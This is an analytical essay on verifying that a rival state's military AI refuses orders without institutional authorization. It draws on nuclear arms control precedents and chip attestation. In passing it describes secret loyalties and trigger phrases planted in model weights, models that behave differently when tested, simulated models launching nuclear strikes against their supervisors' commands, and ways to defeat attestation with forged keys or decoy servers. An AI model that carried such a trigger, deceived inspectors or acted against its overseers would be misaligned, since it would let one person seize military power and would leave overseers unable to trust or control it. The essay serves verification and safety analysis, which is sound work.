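# Verifying that a rival state's AI refuses orders that lack institutional authorization

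## What a rival would have to prove, and where things stand

Armed forces use AI to analyze intelligence, recommend targets and support command decisions, and they may eventually let it issue orders. A government that does this has reason to reassure others that no single person can turn the system into a private weapon. One way is to declare that the AI acts only on orders that the state's institutions have properly approved. In arms control, verification means finding out whether such a declaration is true. There is no established method for verifying this one and, it seems, no research devoted to the problem. The relevant evidence comes from nuclear arms control, proposals for monitoring agreements on AI training, and experiments on commercial or small research models, and it only partly applies.

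In a hypothetical case, State B has an AI system that plans strikes and sends orders to the units that carry them out. State B declares that the system releases an order only with valid approvals from both the defense ministry and the general staff. State A, its rival, wants to know whether that is true. State A is the verifier and State B is the inspected state.

State B's declaration concerns institutional authorization, which means approval through the offices and procedures named in a state's law or constitution, rather than one person's command. An authorization check is supposed to enforce this. In this step, an AI system determines whether an order has the approvals its rules require, and refuses the order if it doesn't. A system without this check obeys whoever has access to it.

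### Where the check can sit

A modern AI system is built around its weights, a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to its input. The configuration is everything else that shapes the system's behavior, including standing instructions that the model reads before each task, small sets of add-on weights, filters, permissions to use particular tools, and lists of valid credentials.

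State B could build its check into the model's weights by training the model to decline any strike order that lacks the two approvals. The trained model may catch problems that a simple rule would miss, such as an approval that is a year old or covers a different target. But nobody can read the rule directly from the weights, so inspectors would have to infer it from the model's behavior or from difficult analysis of its internal activity.

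The check could also be a standing written instruction in the configuration to release nothing until both offices have approved. Inspectors can read it in a moment, but a technician can delete it just as fast, and the model may not follow it reliably.

The remaining option is a gate between the AI and the communications network, run by separate software. Each office signs the order with its own secret cryptographic key, and the gate blocks any message that lacks either signature. The gate doesn't depend on the AI's judgment, and because it is ordinary software, inspectors could in principle read all of its code. But it protects only the communication line where it is installed, and it will let a mad order through if both signatures are valid.

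A careful state would probably combine these. The choice determines what State A needs to inspect. An inspector who studies the weights for weeks learns little about a check that is one line in a settings file.

### Why a state's AI should refuse orders at all

Legal scholars have developed most fully the proposal that government AI should sometimes refuse its own government's orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast "law-following AI" with AI henchmen, which are loyal to the person in charge and have no built-in legal limits. They use a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and the prospect of prosecution would give them some reason to do so. Because the threat of prison would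 not deter an AI unit, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan conclude that refusal must be built into the system before it is deployed. They suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified evaluation method, that the agents follow the law.

The later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds a second duty, defining a law-following system as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. It reports that few participants disputed the central premise for government use, that the threat of lawsuits and prosecution will restrain AI agents less than it restrains officials.

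An authorization check is narrower than law-following AI because it covers only who approved an order, not whether the order is otherwise lawful. If both of State B's offices signed an order to bomb a hospital, the order would pass. This narrowness makes verification somewhat easier. Law-following AI has to deal with uncertain law, and the workshop participants doubted that perfect obedience is even desirable for many laws, whereas whether two offices have approved a given strike usually has a definite answer. There are still hard cases, such as when a bomb has destroyed one of the offices, a deputy signs for an absent minister, or the approval covers "the northern depots" and the plan lists a depot whose location is in dispute.

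O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law-following AI will behave the same way when nobody is watching, and whether a user could switch off its constraints with a secret phrase. Both questions apply unchanged to State B's system. They are writing about a government that must satisfy its own legislature, and they are mainly concerned with domestic power such as surveillance and policing. A foreign rival has the same questions but far less access and far less reason to trust the answers.

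The argument about power, as distinct from legality, comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought. Forethought argues that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers to fire and clerks to process paperwork, and that each of them can refuse. AI that replaces them removes this obstacle. A leader could openly insist on systems that obey him alone, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Or someone could build in a secret loyalty, a trained and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests. A few people may also gain exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at planning, weapons design or hacking. Forethought's remedies include rules that AI systems follow the law, audits of models together with their training data and training code, and a limit on how many military AI systems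 any one person can direct. The paper is about AI much more capable than what existed when it was written, in April 2025. Forethought tailors its remedies to democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with another power rises. The head of state wants the robots to obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone wants them quickly. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations, although nobody set out to build robots that would.

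That gives State A a reason to care how State B's system works, even if it doesn't care about State B's constitution. Waiting for two offices to approve an order takes time. If State A's commanders believe that State B can strike on one person's word, they will argue against requiring a second signature on their own side, and good evidence that State B waits would weaken their case. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council gave a real instance of this pressure, saying that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. State A also has a more direct reason, because Forethought argues that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could leave the coup's leaders in control of much of the world. In that case, State A's security depends on how hard State B's system is to seize.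 These arguments rest on scenarios and have no historical record behind them yet. A verified check would not end the competition either, since both states could wait for signatures and still race over everything else. Whether State A should make its own restraint conditional on State B's is a separate matter.

### Five things State A would have to establish

State B's declaration sounds like one claim. It contains at least five:

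1. Identity: the model that State A examines is the one that State B uses.
2. Behavior: the model refuses unauthorized orders, including kinds that nobody foresaw.
3. Completeness: no other route exists by which an order can take effect.
4. Authority: the institutions themselves control the approvals.
5. Persistence: all of this stays true after the inspectors leave.

Each can fail while the other four hold.

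Suppose State B shows the inspectors a model that refuses every improper order, while the command center runs a different file. The inspectors may correctly find that the first model refuses, that orders cannot bypass it, that the two offices hold its keys, and that nobody plans to alter it. State A would still have no evidence about the second model, even if it happened to be just as strict. Hashes and attestation can help address this gap. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if any part of the file changes, so inspectors can compare the hash of the file they studied with the hash of the file in use. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software and weights it has loaded.

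Even the right model may approve an order it should refuse. A colonel could attach last month's approvals to a new list of targets, and the model could treat them as current. The weights could also contain a trigger, an input or circumstance that switches on otherwise absent behavior. For example, three words known to the ruler's aides could make the model treat any order as approved. Both are failures of behavior, because the order goes through the authorization check and passes. State A's ability to discover them depends on its access. With black-box access, inspectors can only send inputs and read outputs, and they are unlikely to guess the three words. With white-box access, they can examine the weights and internal activity. Both kinds of inspection are complicated by evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

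State B's government may not know about the trigger either. Forethought thinks secret loyalties are most likely to come from the leaders of AI projects. It describes how a chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI could have it make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones. A military could then buy the models without knowing about the loyalty. State B could therefore make a false declaration that it sincerely believes, so it has a domestic reason to want some of the same checks as State A.

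Completeness fails when an order can bypass the check. Even if the strike-planning AI refuses every unauthorized order, a maintenance account on the same network might be able to send commands straight to the launchers. Any such route is an override path. State B's generals could also telephone a human launch crew, and no inspection of an AI system will prevent that. But the crew might refuse, and Forethought worries about losing this older safeguard. A hidden route matters more as the launchers become more automated. A declaration that covers one AI system but omits a second one at a regional headquarters could be accurate and still give State A very little assurance.

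The failure of authority leaves no mark on the machine at all. The model is the declared one, it accepts only genuine signatures from both offices, and every order passes through it. Both signing keys, however, lie in a safe in the ruler's private office. The software registers two institutions where there is one man. He might get the same result by appointing his brother to one office and his son-in-law to the other, and then even the location of the keys would look correct. (If two people each claim to be the lawful defense minister, the trouble is of another kind again, and cryptography cannot settle it.)

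State B would have to prove persistence, meaning that its system stays compliant after an inspection. A technician could delete a line from the standing instructions or load an older set of weights a few days after the inspectors leave. How much State A should worry depends on the reversal time, which is how long State B needs to make a compliant system non-compliant after an inspection. If the reversal time is an hour, a visit every six months provides evidence about only two days in the year. Forethought concedes that a version of this problem exists within a single country, where a powerful leader may remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It is somewhat reassured by safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. State A would want to know whether State B has any arrangement of that sort.

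Because State A needs all five parts, moderate confidence in each leaves it with much less confidence in the whole declaration. If it were 90 percent sure of every part, and the parts were independent, it would be about 59 percent sure of the whole (0.9 to the fifth power). To be 90 percent sure of the whole, it would need to be about 98 percent sure of each part. Assuming independence is a simplification, and the true figure could be higher or lower. A state that readily opens its command center is probably also honest about its keys. But a state that means to cheat needs only one part to fail, so it will look for the one the inspectors check worst.

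### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No published statement by the United States or China comes close to State B's declaration. The two governments have instead endorsed human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). China's summary of the meeting repeated the position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The two countries' first formal talks on AI, held in Switzerland in May 2024, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

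Talks resumed under President Trump. After he visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are nearly the same except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence," or SI. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November, but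 it is unclear whether it took place.

Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding arrangements that make rivals less opaque to each other, and she notes that they include no means of enforcement or verification. State A could still learn something about State B's system through an incident channel, but only after a failure and only if State B chose to report it. The dialogue might yield a little more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would help somewhat with the question of behavior, but neither side could use them to learn which model the other had deployed.

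The statement closest to the running example came from Bessent on November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." In his fuller remarks, quoted in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, "any military decisions" narrows to "major military actions" and then to a "major military operation," which would exempt a great deal.

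The evidence that this agreement even exists is mainly Bessent's word. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, wording general enough to apply to any AI system, including a chatbot. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, observed that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. It also asked whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, which the American side had not explained. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of the month that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.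 The political climate does not favor inspections, since Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit that week that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, reported that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

Even if both governments meant what they said and could prove it, State A would still not have what it wants, because human involvement and institutional authorization are different conditions. One person is enough to satisfy the first. A human is involved when a lone colonel in State B types an order and the AI carries it out, or when the ruler uses the system against his own parliament. Forethought's singularly loyal army would also meet the Shenzhen standard as long as its master gave the orders himself.

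An order can also be properly authorized without a person taking part in each strike. State B's defense ministry and general staff could both sign, with full legal authority, an instruction that lets the AI choose and strike targets for the next thirty days. On the stricter reading of Bessent's words, State B would be in breach because no person would take part in any particular strike. Inspectors verifying the Shenzhen understanding would look for a person at the moment of decision, while those verifying State B's declaration would have to find out who approved the order, what office gave that person the right to approve it, and whether the order could have gone ahead without the second signature.

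## What nuclear arms control learned about checking locks and settings

Nuclear weapons have had authorization checks since the 1960s, and nuclear rivals have made promises to each other about software settings. Arms control never produced a good way to confirm either. It worked better for things inspectors could count or compare, and State A could borrow some of those methods.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without a code. The people who hold the weapon don't have the code until a higher authority sends it to them to authorize the weapon's use. The earliest links were combination locks of three or four digits. Newer ones take up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after several wrong entries.

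President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy permissive links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, and set out the decision in a White House memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). American officials worried about a general acting on his own and about unstable allied governments with American weapons on their soil.

In 1971 the United States reportedly offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which developed a similar system. American officials reasoned that locks on one side gave only half the possible protection. The United States could benefit from Soviet locks without verifying them, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a rogue colonel from launching a missile.

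If Moscow had wanted proof about the American locks, a briefing could have explained how they worked, and a sample could have shown that the mechanism was sound. Neither would have shown that a particular warhead in West Germany had one. The components sit deep inside the weapon, and their details are secret. The Clinton administration later refused a Chinese request for information on the locks because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American weapon design. A government with that concern is unlikely to let a rival look inside a warhead to check for a lock.

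A general assurance from Washington would not have settled the matter either. According to popular accounts, the NATO installation was finished by September 1962, yet six months later the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made developing the locks an urgent national task. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various tactical nuclear weapons still had no such locks. An official who told Moscow in 1970 that American weapons had them could have sincerely believed it and been wrong about many of the weapons.

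A lock can also be installed but provide no protection. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command feared that codes for its Minuteman missiles would be unavailable in an emergency, so it set them all to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, but this could mean only that nobody had ever enabled one for a real launch. If Blair is right, an inspector could have confirmed that the lock worked without learning who could open it. State B could create the same problem by giving every technician in the command center both signing keys.

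Even a working permissive action link protects only against people who hold the weapon, not those who hold the code, such as a ruler with both of State B's signing keys in his safe.

### Promises about targets

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would order their strategic nuclear missiles "detargeted" by May 30, so that the missiles would have no targets in day-to-day operation. Their *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, has no provision for verification. Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar pledge to each other in June 1998.

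These pledges are the closest precedent for State B's declaration, because they concerned a setting in a computer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, three of the four types of American strategic missile carried no targeting information after the change. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference for alignment, so the Air Force aimed it at the open ocean. The day after the deadline, the Defense Department reported that the United States had detargeted its missiles, according to a summary in the same organization's *Mutual Detargeting News*.

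Russia had to trust that American missiles had been retargeted, and the United States had to trust the same of Russia's. *Strategic Detargeting*, a commentary published in The Moscow Times at the time, noted that neither side had let outside observers confirm the new targeting. A missile aimed at the ocean looks the same as one aimed at a city. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the data in the guidance system, and a military that allowed this would risk exposing both its war plans and its computers.

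Even if an inspector could read the missiles' target settings, a complete and honest inspection would be poor evidence of what the settings were later that day. The Federation of American Scientists says the missiles can be retargeted in seconds to minutes. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reports that officers could reload their computers within minutes of a coded signal from central command, and cites Russian analysts who considered the detargeting pledge impossible to verify.

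Because a missile can be re-aimed in minutes, a country also gains little by secretly keeping it aimed at a city in peacetime. Both countries may well have kept their promises, but the promises would still have offered little reassurance in a crisis. The same would be true if State B's authorization check were one line in its standing instructions. State B would have little reason to delete the line until it wanted to strike, and from then on State A could place little trust in it.

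Detargeting was still useful without verification. The Moscow Times commentary argued that it made an accidental nuclear war less likely. A missile aimed at the ocean and launched by mistake would land there whether or not the other side believed the pledge. State B's check could likewise stop a confused officer even if State A never trusted it. Most of this benefit disappears when the danger is a deliberate order.

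In May 1997 Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to a promise not to target those countries, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts. Removing the warheads would have been much easier to check, because a missile without a warhead is physically different from a missile with one.

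### Counting neutrons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on such a physical difference. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. The SS-25, with a range of 10,500 kilometers, remained legal, and the Soviet Union planned to station it at some former SS-20 bases. The SS-25 traveled in a sealed canister, which American negotiators worried might conceal an SS-20.

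An SS-20 missile had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this difference. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and took benchmark measurements, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. At later inspections, the team took neutron measurements outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. The missile passed if the two differed by no more than 50 percent; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

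Dupree notes in *Radiation detection in treaty verification* that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. Such a generous tolerance presumably worked because three warheads are so different from one. The Soviet Union couldn't remove that difference by changing a setting, and if the neutron readings were unclear, someone could open the canister and look.

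In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use this case to argue that AI is a different sort of problem. They describe the two missiles as externally identical, which is a slightly stronger claim than the worry about canisters, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful AI behavior before it happens. They also argue that research into models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

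Their argument needs some qualification, because parts of an AI system are easy to measure. Inspectors can count chips and record how much electricity a data center draws. Fujimoto and Benz themselves call computing power quantifiable and verifiable, and propose monitoring it in military AI. They suspect that it tracks particular risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

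Even if the hypothesis is right, State A can't answer its question by measuring computing power. State B could train one copy of its strike-planning model to refuse any order without both approvals and another to obey the ruler. The two copies would have the same number of weights, run on the same chips and use about the same amount of electricity. Only the values of the weights would differ. Those values are physically present in memory, so inspectors could hash the files and learn that they differ, but not which model refuses. Inspectors also couldn't do the equivalent of opening the canister, because a person who looks at billions of numbers will not see a disposition to refuse.

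Records produced by the AI would not fill the gap. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays logs of secure authentications and confirmations from an ally while its actual reasoning discounts them and moves toward a preemptive strike. The example is invented, but simulations they cite by Xu and colleagues (2025) give it some support. In those simulations, language models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The models were general-purpose ones from 2024 and early 2025 playing a role, so this is only weak evidence about a purpose-built military system, but it gives State A a reason to seek evidence beyond the AI's logs.

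Fujimoto and Benz also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the large number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capabilities, and the fact that most biological research has both peaceful and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

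Nuclear arms control faced the same kind of problem, because neutron counts did not measure Soviet intentions either. Negotiators chose a limit that inspectors could connect to something they could count. State B could make a similar choice by relying on a separate gate, rather than the model, to block unauthorized orders. The gate could have two physical key readers, one at the defense ministry and one at the general staff, with cables that inspectors could trace.

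### Comparing warheads without learning their design

A neutron count from outside a canister reveals little about a warhead. Future treaties might require much more detailed measurements because they may cover stored warheads, which inspectors can't count by counting missiles. But a detailed image would expose the warhead's design, which the host would never allow. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyzes it internally, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

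*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes two kinds of test such a device could run. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Its weakness is that the host knows the thresholds and so knows which fakes will pass. (State B would have the same advantage if it knew in advance which improper orders the inspectors planned to send.) A template test, which compares the whole item with a reference warhead, is harder to fool but involves more sensitive data.

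The three researchers wanted a template test that never records the sensitive data. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and finds that they match, so he is fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, and Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles the buckets started with.

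The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, replaces marbles with neutrons. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead and a target count, which is the number of neutrons each detector would record with nothing in the beam.
2. The host privately works out how many neutrons the reference warhead lets through to each detector. It preloads each detector with the difference between that number and the target.
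3. The host presents the reference warhead, a second warhead and two preloaded sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set goes with which warhead.
4. The host exposes both warheads to the same amount of neutron radiation, and the detectors add the new counts to the preloaded ones.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If the warheads match, every detector shows the target count, apart from random variation.
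6. The two sides repeat the test with new detectors and a new random choice.

Suppose the target count is 5,000 and the reference warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 2,000 counts. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000, with random variation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000). A fake that lets 3,800 neutrons through brings it to about 5,800, too far above 5,000 to be chance. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only counts near 5,000 across all the detectors, which he could have predicted beforehand.

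The host could cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match the fake. But the inspector decides where that set goes, so the trick has a one in two chance of working in a single round. If a mismatch always shows up, the chance of the trick working five times in a row is about 3 percent (0.5⁵). Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

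The 2014 results came from calculations. Researchers later built a small version that used blocks of aluminum and steel instead of warheads. It distinguished the correct arrangement from altered ones, although the result for the subtlest change was borderline.

A panel organized by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a more basic limitation. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) explain in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the protocol shows only that the items are the same, so every one of them could be an empty container. The inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference item is a real warhead. Taking it from a deployed missile helps, and the panel suggested comparing several warheads from randomly chosen missiles, since a host would find it harder to plant fakes in all of them.

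It is easier to verify that two AI models are the same than that two warheads are, because inspectors only have to compare hashes, which reveal almost nothing about what is in the files. Finding a reliable reference model to compare against is harder. A state is unlikely to keep dummies on its missiles, so deployment is decent evidence that a warhead is genuine, but a model's deployment in State B's command center is no evidence that it refuses unauthorized orders.

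The panel thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable whatever the measuring technique. State A could use it too. If inspectors decide on arrival which of State B's machines to examine and which orders to send, State B has to prepare every machine for every order they might send, or risk facing a test it hasn't prepared for.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

Any inspection device has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. Before agreeing to use the device, the host must be sure that it will not leak secrets. Glaser and colleagues call this certification. The inspector must be sure that the device works as designed and that its readings are genuine, which is called authentication. Authentication is difficult because the device will usually stay with the host between inspections, and the host might tamper with it.

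The two requirements conflict. An inspector who doubts a green light will want to take the device apart, but its memory may contain the measurements that the host wants to hide. More complicated electronics give both sides more to worry about. The zero-knowledge protocol is appealing largely because it can use simple detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and lets both sides see the final counts.

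It doesn't entirely remove the conflict between reassuring the inspector and protecting the host's secrets. Marleau and colleagues point out that an inspector will want to see the equipment reject a fake, because the host might have arranged for every test to pass. But when an item fails, the pattern of counts can reveal part of the preload and with it part of the warhead's design. Even a slight misalignment between a genuine warhead and the detectors could leak some of this information.

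Negotiators used simpler methods for simpler equipment. During INF inspections, the Soviet escorts could watch the whole measurement, and both sides recorded and processed the data. Under the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the inspecting side had to hand over one of each item of its radiation equipment for the host to buy or examine before its first use, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The host could then look for hidden functions at its own pace.

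State B would have more to fear from an inspection device than the Soviet Union did. A neutron counter outside a canister can't alter the missile inside, but a device that connects to a command computer to take a hash might copy the weights or the war plans, or change something on the computer. Pakistan similarly suspected that American permissive action links might contain a kill switch. State A would worry that the device was reporting the hash of an approved file while the computer ran a different one. Equipment for checking AI would have to satisfy both states, and its chips would be much harder to examine than a neutron counter.

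## Using hardware to prove which model is running

To learn which model State B's chips are running, State A could ask for attestation. Chip companies already sell the technology. A business that rents a computer in someone else's data center can use it to check that the owner hasn't installed spyware.

### How a machine reports what it loaded

Suppose State B's strike-planning system runs on a server with several GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models. Attestation would go roughly like this:

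1. At the factory, the maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. The chip can sign messages with the key, but nobody is supposed to be able to read it out.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each component before using it and adds that hash to a running record.
3. State A sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the record and the random number together.
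5. State A checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the record with a value that the two states have agreed on.

The running record is itself a hash. The machine updates it by the same rule every time:

new record = hash(old record joined with hash(component))

Say the server loads five components in order: firmware (the low-level software that starts the chip), the operating system, the program that runs the model, the weights, and the standing instructions. The record changes with each one. If State B loads different weights, the record is wrong after the fourth component and still wrong after the fifth, even though the standing instructions are the approved ones. State B can't fix this by loading something extra at the end, because it would need a component whose hash turns the wrong record back into the agreed value, and with a good hash function nobody can find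 one. A dishonest program can't hide its presence either, because the machine records it before it runs, and later software can add to the record but can't erase anything.

The random number prevents State B from saving a valid answer and sending it again after switching models. Every answer has to include the new number, and only the chip can sign the answer.

State A can calculate the agreed value itself from the files its experts have examined. The examination may take weeks and probably has to happen outside the command center. Attestation then lets State A apply the experts' findings to a machine they have never touched.

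Commercial versions are more elaborate. In the American company Nvidia's system, five certificates connect the signed report to the company's root certificate, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU creates a separate signing key when it starts and certifies it with the built-in key. Large models run on several GPUs at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that covers the whole group, encrypts the links between the GPUs, and combines the GPU's report with one from the server's main processor.

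However, the metadata in Nvidia's report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the AI model. Another program, which the machine has already recorded, has to hash the model's weights and add the hash to the record. Researchers have begun to build such tools. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, is a system for attesting properties of large generative models on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. State B's standing instructions, add-on weights and lists of accepted credentials would also need to be hashed and recorded, since changes to anything left out would not show up in the record.

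### What a valid result leaves open

A valid result shows that a chip with a genuine key loaded the recorded weights and software when it last started. It doesn't show that the model refuses unauthorized orders, because the chip would also sign a record of a model that obeys them.

Attestation also doesn't show that State B has no other chips in use. It doesn't even reveal where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. State B could keep a compliant server to answer State A's messages while another server plans the strikes. To rule this out, inspectors would have to find the chip that answers the messages and trace the cables from it to the units that receive its orders.

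The measurement also records the machine's state only at launch, so it will not change if an administrator edits the standing instructions through a settings page while the system is running. State B could use a program that accepts such edits only at a restart, but State A would have to read the program's code to confirm this.

Attestation is more useful for checking that the same model is still running. State A could send a random number every hour for almost nothing, whereas even a visit every six months is expensive. An officer in the command center could type the number into a terminal and read back the signed answer, so State B wouldn't have to connect the computer to a foreign network. To hide a swap, State B would have to restore the original model before the next answer was due. But State A would still have to interpret a missing answer, which could mean a power cut, a military exercise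 or the start of a coup. State B would be most likely to stop answering during a crisis, when State A would most want to know which model was running.

Routine maintenance is also a problem, because every security patch changes the record and the two states must then agree on a new value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this type. State B would have to either ask its rival to approve patches throughout the year or leave known holes in its command system.

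### When the rival owns the machine

Commercial attestation protects a customer from the owner of a computer, and it works because both trust the company that made the chip. In verification between rival states, State B owns the computer and may also control the chip company.

If State B makes its own chips, a company under its jurisdiction holds the root key. That company could issue a genuine certificate for a key that isn't in any chip, and a small program with the certified key could sign whatever record State A expected to see. The signature would be valid, so checking it wouldn't reveal the forgery. This is a realistic concern, since Baker and colleagues list China's Huawei among the companies that have built or announced features of this kind.

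State B could instead buy chips from a company in State A. Then State B would be the one with reason to worry, because it would be planning its wars on hardware designed by its rival's industry. Checking the chips for hidden functions wouldn't fully reassure either side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

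State B also has physical possession of the machine. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial attestation, including Nvidia's for GPUs, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel, in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that its products aren't designed to withstand them. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), gave the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD did issue fixes for another flaw that required physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that one out of scope too. The makers' position is reasonable for equipment in a cloud company's locked building, but here State B owns the building and has the time, money and motive to attack its own machines.

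Researchers who want to use attestation to verify treaties accept that a state might be able to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests attestation as a way to show that the model in use is the one that was evaluated, but warns that existing chips may not hold up against a well-funded state. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says current products are probably good enough for commercial models, but if the United States or China made a determined attempt to break these products, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them."

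Baker and colleagues propose better chips, with open designs for the security features that outside experts could examine closely before anyone built them in. They also suggest that a chosen verifier, instead of the maker, could approve the chip's low-level software. Replacing the existing chips might be ruinously expensive for an agreement on AI training, since four million GPUs would cost $120 billion at the paper's figure of $30,000 each. State B's command system needs far fewer. If it ran on 100 GPUs, replacing them all would cost $3 million at that price, which is trivial for a military.

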